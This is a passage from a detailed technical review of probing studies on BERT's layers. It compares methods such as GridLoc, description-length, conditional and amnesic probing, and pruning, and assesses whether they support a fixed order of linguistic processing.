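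A probe can identify tense almost as well without BERT. Conneau and colleagues averaged the word vectors in each sentence using fastText, an older system in which a word's vector does not depend on its context. A probe on these averages scored 89.1 on tense, less than one point below BERT's best layer. They attribute this to redundancy, because in 95.2% of the test sentences the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence. A probe can therefore get most answers right without finding the main verb. This shortcut is weaker for subject and object number, where the equivalent figures are 75.9% and 78.7%, but probes on the averages still scored 82.1 and 79.8.

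Some of the labels are also wrong. Conneau and colleagues took them from an automatic parser, and when one of the team checked 200 sentences per task, the parser was right on 85% for tense and 84% for tree depth. *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar, 2021) leaves out subject number because so many singular names ending in "s", such as Zeus and Lois, were labelled plural. Such errors are systematic, so a probe can learn them. They don't necessarily favour one layer over another, but they make differences of a few tenths of a point even harder to interpret.

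### The depth of the information or the depth of the marker?

The word-content scores point to a problem with using a single vector. Layer 1 scores only 24.9 after one step of processing, while the averaged fastText vectors score 91.6. The low score is probably because little information about the words has reached the marker by layer 1, not because BERT has lost that information. A probe on the marker finds the layer at which information has reached it, which may be well above the layer at which the information is available somewhere in the sentence.

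Mohebbi and colleagues found direct evidence of this when they repeated five of the tasks on BERT-base, using the average of the other tokens' vectors instead of the marker's vector. For bigram shift, accuracy at layer 3 rose from about 65% to 84%, and it peaked at 91% at layer 7, two layers earlier than with the marker. So at least part of the task's apparent depth came from Jawahar and colleagues' use of the marker's vector. This also counts against the tampering explanation, since bigram shift no longer stands out clearly from the other tasks.

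With averaged vectors, coordination inversion still peaks at layer 9, as it did with the marker, after improving slowly from 55% at layer 1 to 76%. Object number peaks at layers 5 to 7, and tense stays at 89% from layer 4 to the top. Among the tasks that Mohebbi and colleagues repeated, the best evidence that BERT handles semantics in its later layers therefore comes from a single task about the order of clauses.

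Two further experiments by Jawahar and colleagues show that syntactic information has no single depth in BERT either. In the first, they represented short phrases by the vectors of their first and last words, then grouped these into ten clusters without using the phrase types. They measured how well the clusters matched the types by normalised mutual information, which runs from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). The score fell from 0.38 at layer 1 to 0.16 by layer 8. By this measure, information about phrases is in BERT's lowest layers rather than its middle ones.

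In the second experiment, a probe predicted whether a hidden verb should be singular or plural. When no noun of the opposite number stood between subject and verb, accuracy rose only from 90.9% at layer 1 to a peak of 95.7% at layer 8. With one such noun, it rose from 40.4% to 75.7% over the same layers, and with three or four, it peaked at layer 9. The grammatical rule is the same in all these sentences, but accuracy improves far more across the layers when the sentence is hard.

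### How GridLoc works

Niu and colleagues wanted a probe that examines individual words as well as layers and can weight the layers differently for each sentence, which the 2019 mixing weights cannot do. Their probe, GridLoc, computes new weights for each sentence in two rounds.

The first round works within a layer. Let h(k,t) be the vector of token t at layer k. A recurrent network, which reads the tokens one after another and keeps a running memory, turns these vectors into outputs r(k,t). The probe compares each output with a learned vector w and converts the results into weights by the softmax function:

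a(k,t) = exp(w · r(k,t)) / [exp(w · r(k,1)) + … + exp(w · r(k,T))]

T is the number of tokens in the sentence. The weights a(k,t) are the attention over tokens, and within each layer they sum to one. The probe uses them to average the layer's vectors into a single vector for the sentence:

v(k) = a(k,1)·h(k,1) + … + a(k,T)·h(k,T)

The second round repeats the procedure across the 12 layers. Another learned vector, u, sets the attention over layers, and the probe averages the layers' sentence vectors with it:

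b(k) = exp(u · v(k)) / [exp(u · v(1)) + … + exp(u · v(12))]

z = b(1)·v(1) + … + b(12)·v(12)

A small classifier then predicts the label from z. Training adjusts the recurrent network, w, u and the classifier together.

A token's influence at a given layer is its attention weight within that layer multiplied by the layer's own attention weight. If "smiled" has 0.9 of the attention within layer 5, and layer 5 has 0.2 of the attention over layers, then the layer-5 vector for "smiled" has a weight of 0.18 in z. A token can therefore get most of the attention within a layer but have little influence on the prediction, if the layer itself has little weight.

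Niu and colleagues ran GridLoc on all ten SentEval tasks with BERT-base and the training settings of Jawahar and colleagues. They trained each probe 20 times, using a different random seed each time to set its starting values. Each run lasted 30 epochs (passes through the training data), and they recorded every epoch.

### Layers vary while tokens stay put

For each task, they took the top layer from every seed and epoch, 600 values in all, and correlated these with the group numbers 1 to 3. Tau was 0.503 over all tasks and 0.134 for syntactic against semantic tasks. As with the single-layer probes, surface tasks were in the lower layers, and syntactic and semantic tasks were mixed together. The doubtful labels for tense and number affect this result in the same way. Recalculating tau with other labels would require the top layers from every run, which the paper does not list.

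Niu and colleagues consider the result more robust because it uses 600 values per task, but these values are not independent. The 30 epochs of a run are successive states of one probe, and all 20 seeds use the same BERT and the same sentences. In one run for odd man out, the layer weights did not settle until around epoch 15, so the 600 values also include probes that had not finished learning. More runs reduce the random error for each task, but there are still only eight tasks. Copying each of the eight best layers from the single-layer probes 600 times would leave tau at exactly 0.269, although it would seem to rest on 4,800 data points.

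GridLoc also leaves the 2019 pipeline order largely untested. SentEval has no tasks for named entities, semantic roles or coreference, and its whole-sentence labels do not identify the relation between two given phrases. The recomputed edge-probing correlations are more relevant to that order than GridLoc's results.

GridLoc adds a measure of how much individual sentences vary around the averages. Niu and colleagues found the layer with the most attention for each test sentence and calculated the standard deviation of these layers within each task. It ranges from 0.58 layers for tree depth to 2.36 for tense. They describe it as one layer or more in all but two tasks, though four of the ten values they list are below one. In Jawahar and colleagues' results, the average best layer is 7.3 for the syntactic tasks and 8.6 for the semantic ones, so the variation between sentences is often about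 as large as the 1.3-layer gap between the two groups.

Some of this variation comes from the probe's random seed. For bigram shift, two probes trained on the same BERT model with different seeds had standard deviations of 2.16 and 0.78 layers, and only the first had a cluster of sentences at layer 12. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) reports the same problem in other text classifiers, where attention could become extremely unstable across seeds on some datasets. A spread across sentences is therefore weak evidence that BERT itself handles different sentences at different depths.

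The tokens are more consistent. In nine of the ten tasks, the probe concentrated on the same token at nearly every layer, and usually on a sensible one:

- the marker at the start for sentence length, and the target word for word content
- the verb, the subject or the object for tense and number, or the word piece that carries the ending
- the swapped words for bigram shift, and the replaced word for odd man out
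- the first word or two for top constituents, and the conjunction for coordination inversion.

Niu and colleagues illustrate this with a few sentences per task and give no overall rate. But Mohebbi and colleagues had already found much the same with a different method. They measured how strongly the probability of the correct label responds to changes in the sentence vector, and used this to estimate each token's contribution. Verb endings mattered most for tense, the swapped words for bigram shift, and "and" or "but" for coordination inversion. Retraining the probes on a tenth of the data gave similar patterns, with average correlations between 0.60 and 0.84 across tasks.

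They also swapped two words and measured, without a probe, how much each word's vector changed. The vectors of the swapped words changed much more than those of the other words, and the size of the change rose through the layers along with accuracy on bigram shift. The agreement on tokens is good evidence about where in a sentence the relevant information lies, but it does not help to order the layers, because the same tokens stand out at nearly all of them.

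### Tree depth, the exception

GridLoc weighted different tokens at different layers when probing for tree depth. Niu and colleagues grouped the tokens by part of speech and averaged the layers at which those tokens drew the most attention. The average was 3.19 for prepositions, 5.03 for verbs, 6.68 for pronouns, 7.18 for punctuation and 7.33 for nouns. Layers picked at random from the 12 would average 6.5, and the figure for prepositions is the furthest from that. The difference between prepositions and punctuation correlated most strongly with layer, at 0.483.

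The first of their two conclusions is that BERT must have linguistic knowledge that the probe did not simply learn from the task, since the labels for tree depth do not include parts of speech. This does not follow, because the probe could have learned to look for prepositions without using any grammatical knowledge in BERT. Prepositions are a small set of common words, such as "of", "to" and "at", which a probe can recognise from their identity alone. They are also a plausible clue to tree depth, because a prepositional phrase often sits inside another phrase and adds a level to the tree.

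The second conclusion is that information from a single step of the pipeline is spread across different layers, which would contradict the idea of one region per step. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) also supports this, since different parts of speech peak at different layers in its Dutch data. GridLoc's averages are less direct evidence because they show where prepositions were useful to a probe for tree depth, which may not be where a probe for parts of speech would recognise them best. And because the attention weights of the tokens in a layer add up to a fixed total, prepositions may lose weight in the upper layers only because nouns and punctuation gain it.

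Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, argue that attention weights can themselves carry information that later parts of a model use, which they call a combinatorial shortcut. GridLoc's recurrent network reads the sentence before the probe sets any weights, so it could in principle work out something about the depth of the tree and pass it to the classifier through the weights it gives to tokens and layers. A preposition could then receive a high weight without its vector being important. Niu and colleagues do not test for this possibility.

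### Does a high weight mean an important layer?

Niu and colleagues prefer attention weights to accuracy partly because they think the weights are not prone to overfitting, since training does not optimise them directly. This is unconvincing because training still changes the weights to reduce the classifier's errors. They can therefore fit chance patterns in the training sentences, just as the rest of the probe can.

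They also write that attention has generally proved a good indicator of importance, but the two studies they cite reach more cautious conclusions. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested text classifiers. Some had two levels of attention, over words and then over sentences, a design much like GridLoc's. Deleting the item with the highest attention weight usually affected the output more than deleting a random item, but in over 80% of cases it did not change the decision. When they deleted items one by one until the decision changed, a ranking based on gradients often needed fewer deletions than the ranking by attention. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention predicts importance only noisily and is "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

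The other study, *Attention is not not Explanation* by Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), answers a paper by Jain and Wallace, who had found other attention weights that led to almost the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention can still offer one explanation among several, and that the alternative weights were less useful than the original ones for guiding a simpler model. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reviewed the wider dispute and found no definitive theoretical support for either side. Most of this work concerns attention over words, and attention over the layers of a frozen model may behave differently.

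Wiegreffe and Pinter also propose freezing the attention at equal weights and retraining the classifier. On one set of news articles, this lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960. They argue that when a model does so well without learned attention, its attention weights cannot explain much. The equivalent for GridLoc would be to fix all 12 layer weights at one twelfth and see how much accuracy each task loses. Niu and colleagues do not report this comparison or any accuracies for GridLoc. For tense, the loss would probably be small, because the single-layer probes do about equally well on half of BERT's layers. GridLoc could therefore easily put the most weight on different layers for different sentences, which may be why tense has the largest spread of the ten tasks.

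## Does the order depend on how a layer's contribution is scored?

The two scores from 2019, centre of gravity and expected layer, put several pairs of tasks in different orders. Each score depends on how a layer's contribution is defined, and later studies defined it in other ways. Most of these studies also probed each layer separately, whereas the 2019 probes mixed several layers.

### Equal weights on vectors of unequal length

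Since longer vectors contribute more at the same weight, a mixing weight is not the same as a layer's share of the mixture. Ignoring the directions of the vectors, and writing ‖hₖ‖ for the length of the vector at layer k, the layer's share of the mixture in BERT-base is

share of layer k = sₖ·‖hₖ‖ / (s₀·‖h₀‖ + s₁·‖h₁‖ + … + s₁₂·‖h₁₂‖)

Suppose two layers each have a weight of 0.5, but their vectors have lengths of 10 and 30. They contribute 5 and 15, so the second layer supplies three quarters of the mixture. If the probe does best with equal contributions, training has to set the weights to 0.75 and 0.25, and the first layer then looks three times as important as the second.

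Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* that mixing weights are unreliable for comparing layers because vector lengths can differ between layers. They measured the lengths of 500 tokens' vectors at every layer and averaged the results over three runs. They found a clear case of the problem in another model. In BERT-base, the lengths stay about the same across layers, though they warn that even small differences could affect the weights. They propose normalising the vectors before mixing them.

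If the vectors in a 24-layer model grew steadily until those at the top were twice as long as the embeddings, a task that drew equally on every layer would have a centre of gravity of about 10.5 instead of 12. Vector length depends on the model rather than the task, so this growth would lower every task's centre of gravity, though not by exactly the same amount. These unequal shifts could easily reverse the order of dependencies and semantic roles, which are 0.12 of a layer apart in the 2019 results, but they are much less likely to remove the two-layer gap between coreference and the next task. The objection therefore seems weak for BERT, although Fayyaz and colleagues measured BERT-base and the centres of gravity come from BERT-large.

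### Labels that a probe can learn from few examples

Probes trained on two different layers may be equally accurate even though one needs far more training examples. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a score that captures this difference. They treat probing as sending a message, where sender and receiver both have BERT's vectors for a set of words but only the sender has the labels. The score is the number of bits needed to send the labels, which is lower when the vectors predict them better.

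The receiver would also need the probe, which could be expensive to send. The "online code" avoids this by sending the labels in blocks. The first block goes out without any prediction, at a cost of log₂K bits per label if there are K possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue to the end. The total is

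L = t₁·log₂K − [log₂p₁(block 2) + log₂p₂(block 3) + …]

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, and p₁(block 2) is the probability that the first probe gives to all the correct labels in the second block. Voita and Titov started with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the amount at each step.

For example, 1,000 labels of four kinds could be sent in blocks of 100, 400 and 500. Without prediction, each label takes 2 bits, so the first block takes 200 bits at any layer. At layer A, each label in the second block takes 0.5 bits with a probe trained on the first 100 examples, and each label in the third takes 0.2 bits with a probe trained on the first 500. The total is 200 + 200 + 100 = 500 bits. At layer B, each label takes 1.5 bits in the second block and 0.2 in the third, so the total is 200 + 600 + 100 = 900 bits. The final probes are equally good at both layers, but the labels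 are easier to learn from layer A.

Code length was also more stable than accuracy when Voita and Titov probed ELMo for parts of speech. The accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2 changed with the random seed, while code length separated the layers clearly with all five seeds. They also tried ten versions of the probe on layer 0, with real labels and with random labels assigned to each word. In eight of the ten versions, accuracy gave the wrong result about which labels the vectors encode, while code length never did.

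Fayyaz and colleagues applied the online code to each layer of BERT-base for five of the edge-probing tasks. They report compression, which is the cost without any prediction divided by the code length:

compression = N·log₂K / L

N is the number of labels. In the example, layer A has a compression of 2,000/500 = 4, and layer B has 2.2. To summarise the 13 layers, they average the layer numbers, weighting each by its layer's compression. The 2019 study used mixing weights in the same way. The code lengths below are in kilobits, and the last two columns are calculated from the published layer scores.

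| Task | Code length, layer 0 | Best layer | Code length, best layer | Code length, layer 12 | Centre of gravity | Centre, gains over layer 0 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic roles | 445.7 | 7 | 253.7 | 308.5 | 6.32 | 6.96 |
| Dependencies | 186.7 | 8 | 73.3 | 101.1 | 6.52 | 7.03 |
| Coreference | 74.2 | 9 | 44.3 | 49.6 | 6.53 | 7.91 |
| Entities | 62.6 | 9 | 31.1 | 33.5 | 6.55 | 7.30 |
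| Relations | 18.9 | 9 | 9.4 | 11.1 | 6.62 | 7.63 |

BERT's vectors become more useful for every task up to layers 7 to 9, and then less useful. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the top layers lose linguistic information because BERT's training requires them to recover the original words, a surface task.

The pipeline order is hard to see here. Semantic roles, supposedly the fourth step, peak first, and entities peak together with coreference. The tasks' centres of gravity are all within 0.3 layers of one another. If compression were equal at every layer, each centre of gravity would be 6.

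The tasks are so close together partly because layer 0 already compresses the labels considerably. For coreference, it achieves 60% of the best layer's compression. Every layer's score includes this initial compression, which moves every task towards the middle. If we count only the compression gained over layer 0, as in the last column, coreference comes last of the five tasks, 0.6 of a layer after entities. Dependencies and semantic roles remain almost level with each other.

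Fayyaz and colleagues did not test parts of speech or constituents, so their results don't cover the first steps of the pipeline. The training sets also differ greatly in size between tasks. With Voita and Titov's schedule, the first probe for relations would train on seven examples, while the one for semantic roles would train on about 600. Comparing code lengths across tasks is therefore risky, but all layers within a task have the same schedule.

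### What a layer adds to the word itself

The embedding alone is enough to identify most parts of speech, so comparing a layer's score with the embedding's can hide what the layer contributes. For example, a layer might no longer encode which word it represents but still encode the tags that depend on context. A probe on this layer might score lower than one on the embedding, even though the layer contains the contextual information that the embedding lacks.

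Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, deal with this by giving the probe both vectors. The usual comparison is

score(layer k) − score(layer 0)

and theirs is

score(layer 0 and layer k together) − score(layer 0 and a vector of zeros)

The zeros keep the probe's input the same size. Both probes have the embedding, so any difference must come from what layer k adds.

Suppose that 90 of 100 words have their usual tag and 10 have an unusual one. The embedding gets only the 90 right. Layer 3 alone gets 88 of the usual tags and 8 of the unusual ones, or 96 in total. Layer 11 alone gets 80 of the usual tags and 8 of the unusual ones, or 88 in total. The standard comparison subtracts the embedding's score from each layer's, which gives layer 3 a gain of 6 and layer 11 a loss of 2. If a probe combined either layer with the embedding perfectly, it would get 98 words right,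 a gain of 8 for both layers.

Hewitt and colleagues measure the gain in bits of usable information, meaning how much a given kind of probe can reduce uncertainty about the label. They used linear probes, the simplest common kind. Without a limit on the probe, the gain would mean little, because BERT computes every layer from the input sentence and no layer can contain information that the sentence lacks. A layer can only make the information easier to extract, much as decrypting a document makes its topic easier to identify.

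They did not test BERT. Their results come from ELMo, which has two layers above its embeddings, and from RoBERTa-base, a later 12-layer model based on BERT's design. For ELMo, the gains in bits were:

| Property | Usual, layer 1 | Usual, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Parts of speech, fine-grained | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
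| Dependency label of a word | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment of a sentence | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Conditioning on the embedding removed much of the apparent decline in part-of-speech information from layer 1 to layer 2. The same happened in RoBERTa. By the usual comparison, part-of-speech information faded in the later layers, but the part that the embedding could not supply lasted much longer. Conditioning also reduced the differences between layers for dependency labels, but did not change the results for named entities or sentiment.

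The abstract describes parts of speech as "accessible at deeper layers of a network than previously thought". This finding is about how long part-of-speech information lasts, not when it first appears. BERT could identify parts of speech in early layers and still retain that information in the top ones, so the finding doesn't show that the first step of the pipeline happens later than the 2019 study reported.

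The expected layer already largely avoids this problem. Each of Tenney and colleagues' cumulative probes has access to layer 0, so a higher layer is not penalized for failing to repeat what the embedding contains. Some of the problem remains because their probes take a weighted sum of the layers, with one weight per layer, while conditional probing concatenates the embedding with the layer's vector.

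### Conditional scores for BERT

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, tested English BERT-base with probes trained on 1,000 sentences and averaged accuracy over ten random seeds. They separated words that had their most frequent tag from words that had any other tag. They expected the second group to need deeper layers, because only context can reveal an unusual tag.

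The accuracy of single-layer probes peaked at layer 4 for the most frequent tags and at layer 7 for the others. Adding the embedding to each probe moved these peaks to layers 10 and 8, respectively. The deeper peak for parts of speech overall is therefore not due to the less frequent tags, whose scores fall more steeply in the upper layers than those of the most frequent tags.

This is odd if the upper layers specialise in ambiguous words. More likely, the peak means little for the most frequent tags. The embedding gets most of them right, so the remaining gains are small, and layer 10 may be only slightly ahead of its neighbours. Kunz and Kuhlmann also tested BERT models for six other languages, and the conditional peak for these tags ranged from layer 3 in Turkish to layer 11 in Swedish.

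Their other two tasks concern syntax. The probe had to predict how many positions away a word's parent (the word it depends on) or grandparent (the parent's parent) is. Conditioning on the embedding left the peak for parents at layer 5 and moved the peak for grandparents from layer 6 to layer 7. The order of these two tasks therefore stayed the same, although conditioning reversed the order for tags.

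### Why a single-layer score can fall while a cumulative score rises

A single-layer probe cannot use information that only lower layers contain, while a cumulative probe can. Suppose a single-layer probe gets 90 of 100 examples right at layer 5 and 80 right at layer 10, but five of those 80 could not be solved from any lower layer. The single-layer score falls by ten points. A cumulative probe can keep the 90 and add the five, so its score can rise to 95.

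Cumulative probes also work better when information is spread over several layers. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) provides evidence that this happens in BERT. When the researchers selected the most useful neurons (individual numbers in the vectors) for a task from the whole network, those in BERT came from all the layers, unlike in the other models they tested, so a probe of any single layer would miss some of them.

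Cumulative scores have the opposite weakness. They cannot show that BERT has lost information, because they should never fall except through overfitting. They still suit the pipeline question better, because a pipeline is defined by when each result becomes available. Kunz and Kuhlmann similarly argue that a tagger's place in a pipeline built by people is where it adds the tags, however long later components keep using them.

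Fayyaz and colleagues' code lengths show how much the choice of scoring method matters. Suppose a probe at each depth could use whichever layer up to that depth gave the shortest code. Its code length would never increase with depth, and the expected-layer formula could summarise the improvements. This only approximates a real cumulative probe, which could also combine layers.

| Task | Best single layer | Expected layer, from bits saved | Expected layer, from compression |
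|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 8 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Entities | 9 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Semantic roles | 7 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Relations | 9 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Coreference | 9 | 4.3 | 5.0 |

Entities and coreference have the same best layer, but layer 1 alone achieves 52% of the total saving in bits for entities and only 19% for coreference. Coreference is now clearly last, as it was on both of the 2019 scores.

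Dependencies and semantic roles swap order between the last two columns, although both columns use the same probes and data. Compression divides by the code length, so saving a bit raises the score more when the code is already short, which gives improvements in later layers more weight. If the order of two tasks depends on whether the score uses bits or ratios of bits, that order is probably not a property of BERT.

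Kunz and Kuhlmann go further and compare each layer only with the one directly below it:

local gain of layer k = accuracy(layers k and k−1 together) − accuracy(layer k−1)

They set negative gains to zero, then divide each gain by the total. For instance, local gains of 12, 6, 3 and −1 points give shares of 57%, 29%, 14% and 0%.

In English BERT-base, the largest local gain came at layer 1 for all four tasks, so the peaks don't show an order. The accumulated shares do differ. By layer 3, BERT had made 83% of its gains for the most frequent tags, 79% for parents, 75% for the other tags and 57% for grandparents. This roughly fits the idea that simpler tasks come first, but only the share for grandparents is well below the others. At layer 1, the other tags were even ahead of the most frequent ones, with 46% against 31%.

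Local gains can also count recovered information as new, a flaw Kunz and Kuhlmann partly acknowledge. Each BERT layer adds its output to the vectors from below, so information can bypass a layer and become easy to extract again later. If accuracy drops at one layer and recovers two layers later, the recovery can be scored as a gain. A cumulative probe would avoid this error because it still includes the earlier layer.

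### Which pairs keep their order

Published studies report figures for dependencies, entities, semantic roles and coreference in BERT using four different scores. The table gives the distance in layers between the tasks in each pair. A positive number means that the two tasks follow the pipeline order, and a negative number means that they reverse it. The first two scores are for the 24 layers of BERT-large, and the other two are for the 12 layers of BERT-base.

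| Pair, in pipeline order | Centre of gravity, mixing weights | Expected layer | Best layer, description length | Centre of gravity, compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic roles, coreference | 2.17 | 2.93 | 2 | 0.21 |
| Dependencies, coreference | 2.05 | 3.78 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Entities, coreference | 2.64 | 4.83 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Entities, semantic roles | 0.47 | 1.90 | −2 | −0.22 |
| Dependencies, semantic roles | −0.12 | 0.85 | −1 | −0.19 |
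| Dependencies, entities | −0.59 | −1.05 | 1 | 0.03 |

Only semantic roles and dependencies come before coreference on all four scores, and dependencies do so by a negligible margin on the last one. Entities miss only because of a tie on one score and a difference of a hundredth of a layer on another, and they come clearly before coreference once the constant contribution of layer 0 is removed. The order within each of the three pairs without coreference changes with the score.

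Only the first two scores are available for parts of speech and constituents as the 2019 study defined them, and both place these tasks first and second among the six pipeline tasks. Parts of speech precede both proto-roles and relations, but no other pair that includes either of those two tasks keeps its order.

Kunz and Kuhlmann's conditional peaks are the only BERT result that places parts of speech after syntax, with peaks at layers 8 and 10 for parts of speech and layers 5 and 7 for syntax. Kunz and Kuhlmann compare tasks only within each pair, because finding a word's parent is a different kind of problem from choosing a tag. The peaks also mark where the information is most complete, but in their results BERT has already made at least three quarters of its gains on both kinds of tag by layer 3.

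## Do pruning, anomaly detection and information removal find the same order?

Nearly all the results so far come from classifiers trained on BERT's vectors, which may learn the task themselves or find information that BERT never uses. Description-length and conditional probing help with the first problem, but they cannot show whether BERT uses the information they find. *What if This Modified That?* (2021) tested this by editing the syntactic information in the vectors. It found evidence that standard BERT uses this information to predict masked words, but no evidence that a BERT model fine-tuned for question answering uses the syntactic information in its own vectors.

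### Pruning BERT down to one task

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, remove parts of BERT instead of adding to it. They set many of its weights to zero, leave the rest unchanged, and search for a subnetwork that can do the task.

To do this, they multiply each weight by a mask. Gradient descent cannot search directly over yes-or-no choices, so the masks are random during the search. Each has an adjustable number θ. At every step, the program draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculates

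S = σ([log(U / (1 − U)) + θ] / β)

mask = min(1, max(0, 1.2·S − 0.1))

Here σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The mask is exactly 0 when S is below about 0.08 and exactly 1 when S is above about 0.92. Raising θ makes a mask of 1 more likely. Training adjusts the θs to minimise

error on the task + λ · (expected share of non-zero masks)

The penalty λ is zero for the first quarter of training and then rises, so pruning begins only after the search has started to learn the task.

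Cao and colleagues pruned BERT-base for three tasks, by default giving all the weights of a neuron the same mask. They still needed a small classifier on top of BERT to output the labels, but it lacked the hidden layer that makes an ordinary non-linear probe powerful. The table compares pruning with the non-linear probe on BERT and on a copy with random weights, where a good probe should fail. The scores are accuracy for parts of speech, the share of words with the correct parent and label for dependencies, and F1 for entities.

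| Task | Subnetwork, BERT | Ordinary probe, BERT | Subnetwork, random copy | Ordinary probe, random copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.4 | 90.3 | 71.5 | 69.2 |
| Dependencies | 86.9 | 76.7 | 39.8 | 42.8 |
| Entities | 87.9 | 84.8 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

Pruning scores higher than the ordinary probe on BERT for all three tasks, but on the random copy it scores much lower than the ordinary probe only for entities. When Cao and colleagues randomised the layers but kept BERT's stored embeddings, the two methods scored about the same. A better argument that the subnetworks rely on BERT's own knowledge is that accuracy stayed high for parts of speech and dependencies with just 72 masks, each keeping or removing a whole block of weights. Seventy-two yes-or-no choices can hold very little information about a task, although this count leaves out the classifier on top.

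The weights that survive pruning are lowest in the network for parts of speech, higher for dependencies and highest for entities. In the copy with random layers, they are spread evenly, so the order comes from BERT's training and not from the search. Because information can bypass a BERT layer, weights tend to survive in the layers whose processing the task needs, which makes their location relevant to the pipeline question.

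Cao and colleagues say that they reproduced the 2019 order. Their order matches the one in the 2019 abstract, which puts dependencies before entities, but both of the 2019 scores put entities first. One possible reason for the difference is that Cao and colleagues' tasks were harder, because their classifiers had to find each word's parent and the boundaries of each name, which the annotation supplied in 2019.

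The amount of pruning also differed between tasks. For each task, Cao and colleagues tried four penalties (λ) and chose the largest that kept the score within 10% of the fine-tuned score. Their published scores imply a λ of 25 for parts of speech and dependencies but only 5 for entities. The weaker penalty may have left weights in the upper layers that the entity task barely needs. The order of parts of speech and dependencies is more reliable because both had the same penalty.

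This method could test the full order, but the experiment covers only the first part and leaves out constituents, semantic roles and coreference. Three tasks in random order would match the pipeline's order one time in six.

### Where anomalies stand out

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, trained no classifier and used no linguistic labels. They ran 1,000 ordinary English sentences through a model and fitted a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, to the token vectors at each layer. The Gaussian has a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the vectors vary around the mean. The surprisal of a token with vector y is

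G = −log p(y) = ½ (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ) + constant

A token has high surprisal if its vector lies far from the mean in directions where ordinary vectors vary little. A sentence's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals.

Li and colleagues then compared pairs of sentences that were the same except for an anomaly, which was of one of three kinds:

- morphosyntactic, where a word has the wrong form ("The cats won't eating the food")
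- semantic, where a verb does not suit its subject or object ("The cats won't bake the food")
- commonsense, where the sentence is acceptable but describes something unlikely ("the customer served the waitress").

For each layer and dataset, they calculated the surprisal gap, which is the average difference in surprisal within a pair divided by the standard deviation of those differences.

In RoBERTa-base, morphosyntactic anomalies stood out from layers 3 to 4, semantic ones only from layer 9 upwards, and commonsense ones at no layer. But in one of the five semantic datasets, which contains sentences such as "The pilot amazed the airplane", the anomalies stood out as early as the morphosyntactic ones. Li and colleagues therefore allow that the real division may not be between syntax and semantics.

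In BERT-base, only the morphosyntactic anomalies produced a clear gap, so their layer can't be compared with one for semantic anomalies. Later summaries can leave this out. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (Hardy and Padó, 2026) describes the split between early and late anomalies as a general pattern, although its own experiments are on other models.

BERT evidently distinguishes the semantically anomalous sentences from the correct ones, despite the missing semantic gap. Its predictions for the masked word favoured the correct version in 79% to 100% of the semantic pairs. But its vectors for the anomalous sentences aren't unusual enough for a Gaussian to detect reliably. At layer 9, where the Gaussian did best on a large set of grammatical tests, it picked out the anomalous sentence in 95% to 100% of the morphosyntactic pairs but only 53% to 73%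 of the semantic ones. The experiment could at best have tested a coarse contrast between form and meaning, and in BERT it found a gap only for form.

### Removing a property from a layer

Neither method tests whether BERT itself uses a property to predict words. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Amnesic Probing* by removing the property from BERT-base and measuring how much its predictions worsened.

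They first trained a linear classifier to read the property from the vectors. If the classifier relies on a single direction w, they can remove that direction from a vector h by projection:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

For example, if h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4). The product w·h′ is zero for every token, so the classifier can no longer tell tokens apart. A new classifier may still find the property in other directions, so they repeated the procedure until a linear classifier did barely better than always choosing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the altered vectors.

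Any large change to the vectors is likely to harm the predictions, so Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions as a control. Removing a property is evidence that BERT uses it only if this harms the predictions more than the control does.

The table gives results for the top layer when BERT can see the word it has to predict. In this setting, BERT gets about 94% of words right with no information removed.

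| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy, random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine-grained parts of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

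Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance. They report a Spearman correlation of 8.5 (p = 0.87), which is impossible because the coefficient runs from −1 to 1. The values in their table give a correlation of −0.09 between probe accuracy and loss of word accuracy, with the same p-value.

But the losses exactly follow the number of directions removed, which falls from 738 for dependency labels to 22 for the end of a phrase. Subtracting the control gives a correlation of 0.58 between the losses and probe accuracy. With only six properties, that could still easily be chance, but it no longer suggests that the two are unrelated. The phrase boundaries are better evidence for the paper's point. A probe can read them from the top layer with 83% to 85% accuracy, where guessing would get 59%, yet removing them does no harm.

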